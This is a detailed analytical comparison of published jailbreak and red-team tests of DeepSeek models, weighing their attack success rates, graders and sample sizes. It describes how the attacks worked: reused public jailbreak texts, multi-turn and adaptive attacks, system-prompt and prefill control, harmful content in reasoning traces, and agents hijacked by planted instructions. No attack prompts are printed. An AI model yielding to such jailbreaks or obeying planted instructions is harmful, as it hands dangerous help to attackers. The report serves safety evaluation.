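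Zhang and colleagues found that R1 gave harmful replies 0% of the time, while Ying and colleagues found a rate of 22.5%, although both studies built on the same government standard and tested the same two models in the same language. The studies used different questions and different rules for counting a reply as harmful. R1 failed to refuse 32.4% of Zhang's questions, so its rate in that study would have been 32.4% instead of 0% if every reply short of a refusal had counted as harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found an even larger effect in tests of three open-weight models, where one group of attacks had an average success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under a stricter grader.

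*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own paper, also compares R1 with V3. As judged by a language model, R1's rate of unsafe replies rose from 25.2% on the original requests to 85.9% with jailbreaks, while V3's rose from 17.6% to 36.4%. This test is not independent, but a developer has little reason to exaggerate its own model's weakness, and the 85.9% is close to what Ying and colleagues found for R1. However, V3 was far more resistant to jailbreaks than R1 in DeepSeek's test and less resistant than R1 in Ying and colleagues' test.

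R1 had an overall rejection rate of 79.8% when run with a separate risk control system. DeepSeek advises developers who host the model themselves to add a similar system.

### The tests side by side

The table leaves out DeepSeek's own test.

| Source | Model attacked | Attack | Number tried | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachwani, for Qualys | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 891 assessments | Language model | 61% failed |
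| Bachwani, for Qualys | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18 fixed jailbreak types | 885 attempts | Not stated | 58% succeeded |
| Unit 42 | A large distilled model, not named | Three multi-turn methods | Seven scenarios | Not stated | "High" rates, no figure |
| Wu and colleagues | Five distilled models, 1.5B to 32B | Seven methods | At most 400 text requests | HarmBench classifier | Refusals less consistent than GPT-4 Turbo's |
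| Murphy and colleagues | Full R1 and R1-Distill-Llama-70B | About a dozen, fixed and automated | Not stated | StrongREJECT | Harmfulness scores; R1 "somewhat less robust" than others |
| Enkrypt AI | "DeepSeek-R1", size not stated | Fixed and adaptive | Not stated | Not stated | 45% for harmful content |
| Adversa AI | "Deepseek R1", size not stated | Four jailbreaks | Four requests | Not stated | 4 of 4 |
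| Ying and colleagues | Full R1 | None | 3,100 cases | Two language models, human sample | 22.5% in Chinese, 62.2% in English |
| Ying and colleagues | Full R1 | Fixed jailbreaks | 1,000 prompts | Language models and people | Typically 80–95% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Full R1 | None, in Chinese | About 463 questions | Not stated | 0% harmful, 32.4% not refused |

Three of the eight testers attacked only distilled models. Qualys's 58% is more relevant than Cisco's 100% to someone running the 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop, and the reverse is true for someone using R1 through DeepSeek's API. Only Murphy and colleagues could have shown how closely a distilled model's results match R1's, but they say little about this in their summary.

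The jailbreak test by Ying and colleagues is the only test of R1 itself with a stated model size, a known number of attempts, a described grader and a success rate. Enkrypt's 45% figure comes without the number of tests, and Adversa's four successes are too few to yield a useful rate. The security firm AppSOC found failure rates for R1 of 91% on jailbreaking and 93% on malware generation, according to HotHardware's *DeepSeek Test Exposes A Nightmare Of Security And Harmful Content Flaws*.

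The testers who used jailbreaks agree that known methods worked on R1 and on the distilled models. Adversa reused a jailbreak it had published almost two years earlier. Murphy and colleagues took several of their jailbreaks from the StrongREJECT paper, which predates R1 by a year, and Unit 42 reported that its attacks needed little or no specialised knowledge. An attacker in early 2025 therefore did not need Cisco's search software to get harmful answers from these models. Adversa's four jailbreaks also all worked on Google's experimental Gemini model, so the problem was not unique to DeepSeek.

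## Comparing releases under one method: the US government tests

The tests of early 2025 covered R1, its distilled models and V3, so they couldn't show whether DeepSeek's next releases were harder to jailbreak. On 30 September 2025, CAISI, the testing centre in the US Department of Commerce, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It tested them alongside four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

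Using a single tester makes models easier to compare because flaws in the method affect all of them. Suppose an old and a new model both have a true ASR of 60%, and a careless grader counts one refusal in four as a success for the attacker. If she grades both models, both score 70%, which is too high but correctly shows no difference between them. If she grades only the new model and a careful grader scores the old one, the new model wrongly appears ten points worse.

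### The 94% and the 8%

R1-0528, which CAISI calls DeepSeek's "most secure model", responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used "a common jailbreaking technique", compared with 8% for the US reference models.

The common technique in the US government tests was probably a fixed jailbreak prompt, or a small number of them. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) describes the attack as public jailbreak prompts. That would make it weaker than the search software Cisco used against R1. A 94% success rate under a weak attack is in one respect more worrying than 100% under a strong one, because the attacker only needs to copy a text. The weaker attack may also help explain why the American models did much better here than in Cisco's test, where attacks on them succeeded 26% to 96% of the time. But the American models tested here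 were also newer, and the effects can't be separated by comparing the two tests.

CAISI announced the findings in a short release and put the methods in a separate full report. The release omits the number of requests, the technique, and who or what graded the replies. It also gives no rate for direct requests, so the 94% has the same ambiguity as Cisco's 100%.

The number of requests is missing, but even a small test would be enough to show that R1-0528 was far easier to jailbreak with this technique than the American models. If CAISI had used only 50 requests, 94% would mean 47 successes, with a 95% interval of about 83% to 99%. A single American model that answered 4 of the same 50 would have an interval of about 2% to 19%.

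The choice of technique is a bigger worry. Developers can train a model to refuse a well-known jailbreak. If OpenAI and Anthropic had already done this for the jailbreak CAISI used, the test would make their models look strong without showing how well they resist others. If CAISI chose the technique because it worked well on DeepSeek's models, that would exaggerate the gap further. CAISI doesn't explain the choice in its release.

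CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it is working with. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to do this as those built on US frontier models. This ratio is easy to mistake for a jailbreak result because the jailbreak rates, 94% and 8%, also differ by a factor of nearly 12.

### What the result implies about V3.1

CAISI's release gives a jailbreak rate for only one of the three DeepSeek models, R1-0528, which it calls the "most secure model". If CAISI based that ranking on jailbreak rates, then R1 and V3.1 both answered at least 94% of the requests, and V3.1, the newest of the three, was no improvement on R1-0528.

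This is the natural reading, but the release doesn't quite establish it. CAISI uses the same label for R1-0528 in its hijacking result, so it may have based the ranking on both tests together. In that case, V3.1 could have had a somewhat lower jailbreak rate and still not have received the label. The release doesn't specify whether V3.1 ran with or without reasoning. The 94% applies to R1-0528, so a rate for V3.1 would have to come from the full report.

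The "most secure" label doesn't show that R1-0528 improved much on R1. Even if R1's attack success rate was 100%, the May 2025 update lowered it by only six percentage points, to 94%.

What did change between these releases was how much the models could do. In its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, CAISI reprinted its earlier capability scores for all three DeepSeek models. That evaluation has no jailbreak result, but two of its benchmarks measure skill at hacking tasks:

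| Model | Cybench, tasks solved | CVE-Bench, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| R1-0528 | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| V3.1 | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| gpt-oss | 49.5% | 42.2% |

V3.1 solved more than twice as many Cybench tasks as R1. If the two models are equally easy to jailbreak, someone who jailbreaks V3.1 gets a more capable assistant. The risk can therefore grow even if the ASR stays the same, because the ASR measures how often a model helps, not how good the help is.

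### The press figures of 95–100% and 5–12%

Ticong reports different numbers for what appears to be the same test. She writes that DeepSeek produced detailed outputs for phishing, malware and other restricted uses in 95 to 100% of tests, while US models complied in 5 to 12%.

The American figures are consistent, since an average of 8% is about what one would expect if the rates for individual models ran from 5% to 12%.

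The DeepSeek figures are harder to reconcile, because R1-0528's 94% is just below the 95–100% range. The likeliest explanation is that the range covers R1 and V3.1 but leaves out R1-0528. This would fit CAISI's "most secure" label for R1-0528, with the other two models slightly above 94%. The mention of "detailed outputs" suggests that Ticong's figures might come from a stricter way of counting, but that would lower the rate for the same replies. Nor can the range be a breakdown of R1-0528's results by type of request, since numbers between 95 and 100 can't average 94.

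That is an inference, since Ticong doesn't say which models the range covers. But her Cybench scores of 40% for V3.1 and 74% for GPT-5 match the 40.0% and 73.5% that CAISI reprinted in December, so she was probably working from the detailed results. She is less reliable on the setup. She writes that all the models ran from local weights, which can't be right for GPT-5 and Opus 4, because their developers have never released the weights.

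For most purposes the discrepancy doesn't matter, because a model that answers 94% of malicious requests is about as exposed as one that answers 97%. The 94% and 8% figures are better to quote because they come from the tester and the 94% is for a named model.

### Objections to the evaluation

The evaluation had an openly political setting. CAISI carried it out under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs the centre to evaluate frontier models from China and assess the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems". Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said in the release that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) repeated the phrase "adversary AI". CAISI lists working to ensure US dominance of international standards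 among its duties.

Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the fullest criticism of the evaluation, calls it a political hit piece. Hartford discloses that he makes uncensored models, which are meant to refuse very little. Much of his essay stresses that there is no evidence of spyware or backdoors in DeepSeek's weights, but none of the six key findings in CAISI's release alleges any. He largely agrees with CAISI on jailbreaks. He accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than heavily safety-trained American ones, and attributes this to DeepSeek having spent less on safety training.

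CAISI was more cautious than Lutnick. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates DeepSeek Lags*, the centre stressed that its results were preliminary and that including a model was not an endorsement.

CAISI's later evaluations include findings favourable to Chinese models, which don't validate the 94% figure but make it less likely that the centre deliberately distorts its results to suit Washington. In May 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. It said it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. Two months later it judged that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

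Hartford's complaint about private benchmarks is stronger. CAISI used both public and private ones in 2025, and outsiders can't check whether a private set of requests is fair or whether the grader made mistakes. Testers have a good reason to keep the requests secret, since a developer who knows them can train a model to refuse those and little else. But testers could still publish the number of requests, the grading rule and a few harmless examples.

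#### Downloaded weights against hosted services

The most important technical objection is that filters on the hosted US models may account for part of the gap. Ticong reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, without whatever filters DeepSeek adds in its own app, while GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only as hosted services. Filters may also account for part of o1-preview's lead over R1 in Cisco's test. CAISI conceded the point in its 2026 work, warning that testing through a developer's API might give different results, especially for safeguards.

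The best comparison is OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, as with DeepSeek's models. If gpt-oss refused most of the requests when CAISI ran it without added filters, open weights alone can't explain DeepSeek's 94%. Lack of ability wouldn't explain those refusals either, because gpt-oss solved more of the hacking tasks than any of the DeepSeek models.

CAISI's release gives no separate jailbreak rate for gpt-oss, but the 8% figure limits what that rate could have been. If the 8% is an average over all four American models, gpt-oss could have answered at most about 34% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. A higher rate would have pushed the average above 8.5%, which no longer rounds to 8%. If Ticong's range of 5% to 12% covers each American model, the limit falls to 12%. Either way, the rate for gpt-oss would be far below that for R1-0528.

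The argument fails if CAISI left gpt-oss out of the "reference models" for this test, but that seems unlikely. CAISI names only four American models, and it doesn't reserve the term for the most powerful ones. It also uses the term for the American model that matched DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini. The full report is still worth checking on this point, because much of the case against the objection depends on gpt-oss alone.

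CAISI included gpt-oss, an open model, among the seven it evaluated, although Hartford writes that it made no comparison with other open models. He suggests that open models generally have fewer safety layers than proprietary ones, and he calls the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" without giving any data. He may be right if he has a stronger attack in mind, since a low rate under one common technique doesn't establish resistance to others. For example, o1-preview's rate rose between Cisco's two tests.

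He makes a fairer point when he asks why CAISI left out Meta's Llama, the French company Mistral's models, and older American models. Llama 3.1 405B failed on 96% of requests in Cisco's January 2025 results, so including Llama might have raised the reference models' average well above 8%. The finding would then have been that some developers had trained their open models to resist jailbreaks and others, including an American company, had not. R1-0528 would have been no safer, but the contrast between the two countries would have been weaker.

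The comparison with hosted services is fair for someone who plans to download a model and run it, because the filters are part of what a hosted service offers. Hartford advises these users to put a separate guard model around any system they build and not to rely on the model's refusals. The 94% may not apply to someone who uses DeepSeek through its app, because CAISI didn't test that configuration.

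### V4 Pro: evaluated twice, with no rate in the text

CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, does not continue the series because it has no jailbreak results. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models and called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. Others tested V4 Pro's refusals at about that time. For instance, FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak written for V3.2 still worked on V4 Pro without changes.

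CAISI tested jailbreaks again in July for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The report is mainly about GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, but the safeguard and security tests also covered DeepSeek V4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three versions of Anthropic's Opus. CAISI completed the work on 8 July, before DeepSeek's general release of V4 Pro in August, so any results for V4 are for the preview.

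The method is much better documented than the one in the 2025 release. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with offensive hacking, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. Many hacking questions have innocent uses, so the stated purpose makes clear that a model should refuse. CAISI first sent each request directly. It then tried 30 public jailbreaks and reported the result for whichever worked best on each model. Language models graded the replies, and CAISI reported the share that were "fully compliant".

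Using the most effective jailbreak for each model addresses the concern about the 2025 technique. Even if OpenAI has trained its models against one well-known prompt, one of the other 29 may still work on them.

Picking the highest of 30 scores tends to overstate the attack's success rate. Suppose all 30 jailbreaks had the same true success rate of 10%, and luck affected each one separately. Each would average 3 successes in 30 requests, but about nine times in ten, the top scorer would get at least 6, or 20%, which is double its true rate. A tester can avoid this by choosing the jailbreak on one set of requests and measuring it on another. CAISI did so in a different part of the assessment but doesn't mention doing so for the 30 hacking requests. The effect is largest for models with low or middling rates and disappears near 100%, where chance can't raise the score much further.

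The results are also imprecise because there were only 30 requests. Each request shifts the measured rate by more than three percentage points, and a model that refused all 30 could still have a true attack success rate of up to about 12%.

CAISI also measured how detailed the replies were, because a jailbroken model may comply without writing anything useful. It listed relevant keywords for each request and calculated the percentage that appeared in the reply. With GLM-5.2, the best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail, so the prompts that got past its refusals also seem to have made its answers worse. The measure is rough, since a reply can contain the right keywords and still be wrong, but it detects empty compliance that a simple count of compliant replies would miss.

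GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests, with and without a jailbreak. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model "appears potentially more robust" against jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models it evaluated. This hedged comparison is the only written statement about V4's resistance to jailbreaks. The scores appear in charts, and the table of numbers in the appendix covers only capability. V4 probably did worse than GLM-5.2, but the text doesn't include the size of the difference or whether V4 did better or worse than Kimi K2.6.

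As in 2025, CAISI tested the models in different configurations. It ran the three Chinese models on its own servers with no added filters, and tested the American ones as the public gets them, with their developers' filters on. Unlike the 2025 comparison, which included gpt-oss, this one had no American open-weight model. GLM-5.2 partly fills that gap. It refused most of the hacking requests without filters, so if V4's rate turns out to be high, its open weights alone won't explain it.

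A good score on these requests has limited meaning, even for GLM-5.2. It refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working exploits without an overtly malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI also points out that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its refusals by altering the weights, so the ASR under prompting is a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse it. This also applies to gpt-oss and every DeepSeek model discussed here.

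The two CAISI tests differ in almost every choice that affects a rate:

| | September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models | R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | V4 |
| Requests | "Overtly malicious", number not in the release | 30 on hacking, and a separate set on biology |
| Attack | "A common jailbreaking technique" | Best of 30 public jailbreaks for each model |
| Counted as a success | The model "responded" | The reply was "fully compliant" |
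| American models | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 |
| DeepSeek's rate | 94% for R1-0528 | In charts only |

Comparing V4's bar on the chart with the 94% would therefore not show whether DeepSeek's models had improved. The stricter rule for success would tend to lower V4's rate, while choosing the best of 30 jailbreaks would tend to raise it. No model was included in both tests, so the results can't be calibrated against each other. CAISI could easily fix this by running R1-0528 and V3.1 through the 2026 test, since the weights of both can still be downloaded.

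## Tests of V3.1, V3.2 and V4 Pro by firms and researchers

CAISI's written findings give a jailbreak rate for R1-0528 but none for any later DeepSeek release. Security firms, FAR.AI and several research groups have tested the later models. Their results for V4 Pro range from a 100% attack success rate to a finding that the model gave fewer unsafe replies when attacked than when not attacked.

### V3.1 with and without a system prompt

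SPLX, which sells security testing for AI systems, published the earliest of these tests, *Deepseek-V3.1 AI Red Teaming* (2025), a month after V3.1's release. It ran more than 3,000 attack scenarios on V3.1 with no system prompt, with a basic prompt based on the instructions that finance software teams usually write, and with a "hardened" prompt from SPLX's own tool.

| System prompt | Security | Safety | Trustworthiness | Business alignment |
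|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.42 | 12.26 | Not tested | 1.58 |
| Basic | 41.07 | 90.35 | 7.75 | 57.74 |
| Hardened | 72.60 | 98.53 | 100 | 84.53 |

Higher SPLX scores are better, unlike ASRs. SPLX doesn't give the formula, but the scores appear to be the percentage of scenarios the model passed. If so, V3.1 failed about 88% of the safety scenarios without a system prompt.

SPLX gives no separate figure for jailbreaks, so the 88% would still not be a jailbreak rate. It counts jailbreaks under security, together with access to sensitive data and manipulation of the model. Its safety category covers harmful and illegal content, but also privacy violations and deception.

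V3.1's security score fell from 50.42 to 41.07 when SPLX added the basic prompt. SPLX attributes the drop to the broader set of scenarios it used in this configuration. Some scenarios, such as getting a model to leak its instructions, are only possible when the model has instructions.

Added safety scenarios are unlikely to explain the rise in V3.1's safety score from 12.26 to 90.35. Even if V3.1 had passed all of them, SPLX would have needed to add about eight for each original one to raise the score that far. A short set of ordinary instructions therefore seems to have made V3.1 much safer in this test.

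SPLX credits its hardened prompt with raising the score from 12.26 to 98.53, although the basic prompt accounted for 78 of those 86 points. The hardened prompt made a bigger difference to security, scoring 31.5 points above the basic one. But SPLX's tool bases its prompts on failures found in earlier tests. If SPLX then retested V3.1 on the same scenarios, the gain shows that the tool can fix known failures but is weaker evidence that it can prevent new ones.

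The first row of the table is closest to what someone gets by downloading V3.1 and adding nothing. The second is closer to a company's customer-service chatbot. SPLX describes V3.1's thinking and non-thinking modes but doesn't say which one it tested.

### V3.1 in single prompts and in conversations

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested V3.1 and seven other open-weight models for Cisco. Attacks on V3.1 succeeded 18.07% of the time with a single prompt and 79.65% of the time over multiple turns.

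| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% |

For the single-turn test, Cisco drew 1,024 prompts at random from its private collection and sent each one once. V3.1 failed on 185 of them, or 18.07% (95% interval about 16% to 21%), the second-highest rate of the eight models.

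In the multi-turn test, an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, acted as the attacker and adjusted its messages to the target's replies, usually over five to ten turns. Cisco gave it 96 malicious aims and five conversational strategies for pursuing each. Against V3.1, the strategies succeeded between 71% and 87% of the time, so the high overall rate doesn't depend on one unusually good strategy.

A model's single-turn rate did not reliably predict its multi-turn rate. Gemma's single-turn rate was only three points below V3.1's, but its multi-turn rate was more than 50 points lower. Cisco attributes this to Google's attention to safety. Gemma was also by far the smallest model in the group, with 1 billion parameters, and may have been worse at carrying out a complicated task over a long conversation.

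The number of conversations behind the 79.65% is unclear. Cisco says it held 499 "across all models", or about 62 for each of the eight. But testing 96 aims with five strategies each would take 480 conversations per model, or 3,840 in total. Neither 480 nor 499 conversations could give a success rate that rounds to 79.65%. The margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way with 62 conversations, and under four with 480. V3.1 did clearly worse than gpt-oss-20b in both cases, but whether it did better than Llama and Qwen depends on which count is right.

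Cisco also used GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge whether each attack had succeeded. It calls this method objective but acknowledges in a disclaimer that a language model judge may produce false positives and false negatives. It also defined failure broadly, counting any response that contained harmful or inappropriate content, revealed a private system prompt or otherwise got around the model's restrictions. The prompts covered 102 kinds of threat. Many of V3.1's 185 single-turn failures may therefore be less serious than the crimes on HarmBench's list.

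Like SPLX, Cisco doesn't say whether V3.1 was in thinking mode, which could matter a great deal. In later Cisco tests by Conley and Chang, the multi-turn rate for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was 44.83 points lower with reasoning on than with it off. V3.1 may not behave like Grok, but a change of that size would move it from fourth place in the table to second-last.

In Conley and Chang's study, multi-turn attack success rates for 15 closed models ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%. The highest rate is above V3.1's 79.65%, though the two studies used different sets of attacks. Multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than single prompts against every model in the 2025 study, but less often against three of the closed models, all from Amazon.

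### V3.2 in broader benchmarks

The V3.2 figures come from studies that cover many models or have another main subject, rather than from red-team reports dedicated to V3.2.

The most detailed test is by Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*. Most of the team work at research institutes in Beijing. They tested models on six kinds of harmful content, first with direct requests and then with five jailbreak methods. V3.2 answered almost none of the direct requests and 9.60% of the jailbreak attempts. The table compares V3.2 with five of the other 17 models for which they give figures.

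| Model | Direct requests | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.00% | 0.07% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.33% | 0.73% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.33% | 9.60% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.33% | 11.07% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.33% | 33.07% |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale | 11.67% | 45.33% |

Twelve of the 18 models had a lower jailbreak rate than V3.2. V3.2's direct-request rate was among the best, so testing only direct requests would have made it look safer than it was.

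The 9.60% rate is almost certainly per attempt. Nearly all the category rates for direct requests are multiples of 2%, which implies 50 requests in each of six categories, or 300 in total. The category rates with jailbreaks are multiples of 0.4%, which fits the same 50 requests tried with each of the five methods. If so, V3.2 answered one of 300 direct requests and gave harmful replies in 144 of 1,500 jailbreak attempts.

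V3.2's rate could be much higher if it were counted by request, as Cisco did with R1. About 10% of the requests got a harmful answer from at least one method if the 144 successes fell on as few requests as possible, and 48% did if each success fell on a different request. The published averages don't show where V3.2 lies in that range.

V3.2-Speciale, a variant that DeepSeek optimised for long reasoning, did far worse than V3.2 both with and without jailbreaks. Tong and colleagues see this as evidence of a trade-off between specialised reasoning and safety. Another possible explanation is that DeepSeek gave the variant less refusal training. The comparison can't separate these explanations, just as Cisco's test of R1 couldn't. A rate for "V3.2" is only meaningful if the tester specifies the variant.

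The choice of requests mattered as much as the choice of variant. Tong and colleagues report that mainstream models answered roughly 23% to 26% of direct requests in a separate set of questions about sciences such as chemistry, biology and pharmacy. V3.2 was near the lower end of that range, but it had answered only one in 300 direct requests in the first set. Most models have had a lot of training on plainly worded requests about crime and hate, whereas a dangerous chemistry question can look like an ordinary one.

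*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) tests three DeepSeek models with the same attack, a single prompt that gives a harmful request a literary framing. The attack succeeded 90% of the time on V3.1, 80% on R1 and 70% on V3.2-Exp, an experimental model released two months before V3.2.

The apparent improvement from V3.1 to V3.2-Exp may rest on very few prompts. The paper presents the three rates as results on 40 prompts, but all three are multiples of ten, and their average of 80% is almost the same as the 79.9% it gives for DeepSeek on the ten most effective prompts. If the rates come from those ten, V3.2-Exp resisted only two more prompts than V3.1, which could easily be chance, and picking the most effective prompts would have raised all three rates. With 40 prompts, the difference would be eight prompts, which is near the limit of what chance might produce.

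*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested V3.2 as the planner for an embodied agent, an AI system that acts in a physical environment. Without a guardrail, an average of 41.91% of malicious instructions led to the harmful outcome, compared with 47.74% when GPT-4o was the planner. The best guardrail reduced V3.2's rate to 15.07%. These rates measure whether an agent carried out a harmful action, not how often V3.2 answers harmful questions in a chat. The study is mainly about the guardrails and reports V3.2's results in an appendix.

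### V4 Pro and the jailbreak written for V3.2

FAR.AI published its test of V4 Pro on 11 May 2026, seventeen days after DeepSeek released the preview. According to *Security Stress Test*, the researchers used DeepSeek's official API to request help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. V4 Pro blocked every direct request, but three jailbreaks got harmful answers 100%, 99.6% and 99.6% of the time, and none fell below 98% in any domain.

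The first jailbreak was a public text written for V3.2 and shared on social media. FAR.AI reused it unchanged and estimates the attacker's effort at about 15 minutes, compared with about 45 and 150 minutes for the other two. Both of those required control of the system prompt, and the third also required a way to supply the beginning of the model's reply. Developers using the API and anyone running the weights can do both. Users of DeepSeek's app normally control only their own messages, so only the first jailbreak could apply to them. FAR.AI didn't test the app, where DeepSeek runs an extra safety component.

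V4 Pro refused every direct request, so the jailbreaks account for all of its harmful answers. The direct-request result makes these rates more informative than Cisco's 100% for R1, which had no such result for comparison.

FAR.AI also found that V4 Pro kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding when jailbroken, but gives no scores for this. In CAISI's test, by contrast, the jailbroken GLM-5.2's answers tended to lose detail.

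FAR.AI doesn't give the number of requests or name the grader. If the 99.6% rate reflects a single failure, there were between 223 and 285 attempts. Five domains with 50 requests each would fit well, since one failure would give 98% in its own domain and 99.6% overall. The 95% interval for 99.6% would then run from about 98% to just under 100%. The grader's identity is the more serious omission, but only a very lenient grader could turn a low rate into one this close to 100%.

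FAR.AI concludes from the reused jailbreak that DeepSeek had left a publicly known weakness unpatched. The evidence supports this, since the old text worked every time on V4 Pro, a new model with new weights. This result doesn't establish that V4 Pro is as weak as V3.2 in general, because FAR.AI doesn't report how well the same text worked on V3.2, and success with one jailbreak is weak evidence about others.

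The reuse also shows a limit of V3.2's 9.60%, which is Tong and colleagues' average across five methods. An attacker needs only one method that works, so a model with a low average can still be highly vulnerable to a text that anyone can copy from social media. Even if DeepSeek blocks the text on its own API, people can keep running a vulnerable version whose weights they have already downloaded.

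FAR.AI has since adopted a measure that remains useful when success rates reach 100%. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by the estimated cost of finding a jailbreak that works reliably. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than about $14,000. None of the leaderboard's four initial models was from DeepSeek, but copying a public jailbreak text for V4 Pro would cost almost nothing.

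### Stored jailbreaks and adaptive attacks on V4 Pro

Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) presents tests that the cloud company commissioned from the firm Superagent. It describes itself as the first public study of these models' safety to its authors' knowledge, but FAR.AI had published its results for V4 Pro two months earlier. Superagent also reached V4 Pro through DeepSeek's API and added no system prompt or filters. It used the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 as the baseline.

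Superagent first ran standard benchmarks. V4 Pro refused 70.5% of HarmBench's 400 text requests and failed on the other 118 without any jailbreak. The other three models refused 96% to 99%. The 400 requests include some for copyrighted text, so the failures may include those as well as dangerous requests.

V4 Pro did much better on StrongREJECT than on HarmBench. Its overall score for refusing harmful requests, the average of its results on the two benchmarks, was 84.42, so its StrongREJECT score must have been about 98.3. That matches 59 safe replies out of 60.

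In its jailbreak benchmark, Superagent sent V4 Pro 100 stored prompts from JailbreakBench, and 11 succeeded, a rate of 11% with an interval of about 6% to 19%. The prompts had been produced by PAIR, an automated method in which one language model writes and revises jailbreaks for another. Because they were written for other models and not revised against V4 Pro, the 11% measures how well old jailbreaks carry over to it. A fresh PAIR search against V4 Pro could succeed considerably more often.

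V4 Pro's overall jailbreak score of 93.5 is the average of its scores on the PAIR prompts and on a second set of 100 stored prompts from another automated method, GCG. Since the attack success rate on PAIR was 11%, the overall score implies a rate of about 2% on GCG. The second column below gives the average success rate for both sets.

| Model | Stored jailbreaks, average ASR | Adaptive jailbreak attempts confirmed |
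|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 1 of 12 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0% | 5 of 12 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.5% | 2 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.5% | 9 of 12 |

For the adaptive test, an AI agent running on GLM-5.2 looked at each model's benchmark results, devised new attacks and changed its approach when one failed. Superagent confirmed an attack as successful only if it worked again on a second run and passed two reviews, one of them aimed at showing that the result was a false positive.

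#### Harmful text in the reasoning trace

In the adaptive test, unlike in the benchmarks, Superagent also counted harmful text in the reasoning trace, which a model writes before its answer and which DeepSeek's API returns alongside it. A model therefore failed if its trace contained forbidden material, even if it refused in its answer. Ubicloud attributes V4 Pro's poor jailbreak result to this pattern but does not report how many of the nine successes depended on it. The number of harmful final answers could therefore be well below nine.

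Counting the trace makes sense if the attacker can read it, because the information is as useful there as in the answer. A company that hides or deletes the trace before customers can see it faces less risk, although the text may still end up in its logs. Superagent advises guarding the trace as carefully as the answer.

Superagent acknowledges several limits of its adaptive test. Each result rests on about a dozen attempts, so one more success changes a score by roughly eight points. The agent chose different attacks for each model and would choose others if Superagent ran the test again. A borderline success counts as much as a severe one. All the attacks came from a single model, and Superagent expects a stronger attacker to find more. It calls the results indicative and warns against averaging them with the benchmark scores.

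Even if the 12 attempts had been a random sample, nine successes would give a confidence interval of 43% to 95% for the success rate. The difference from Claude is too large to be explained by chance, but the difference between V4 Pro's nine successes and Kimi's five could be due to chance.

As in CAISI's tests, Claude had its developer's safeguards, while the open-weight models had little or no such protection. The researchers think this explains most of the gap, but acknowledge that they didn't test it. They also disclose that Claude Code, running on Opus 4.8, helped them run and write up the study, in which Opus 4.8 came first. GLM-5.2 generated the attacks, so Claude Code's involvement may not have affected the counts, but it is a reason for independent replication.

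### A benchmark on which attacks seemed to make V4 Pro safer

Maple, Yucel and colleagues got a very different result in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), by an industry consortium and its academic partners. V4 Pro gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to direct requests. The paper shows V4 Pro's rates only in a chart, with no exact figures in the text.

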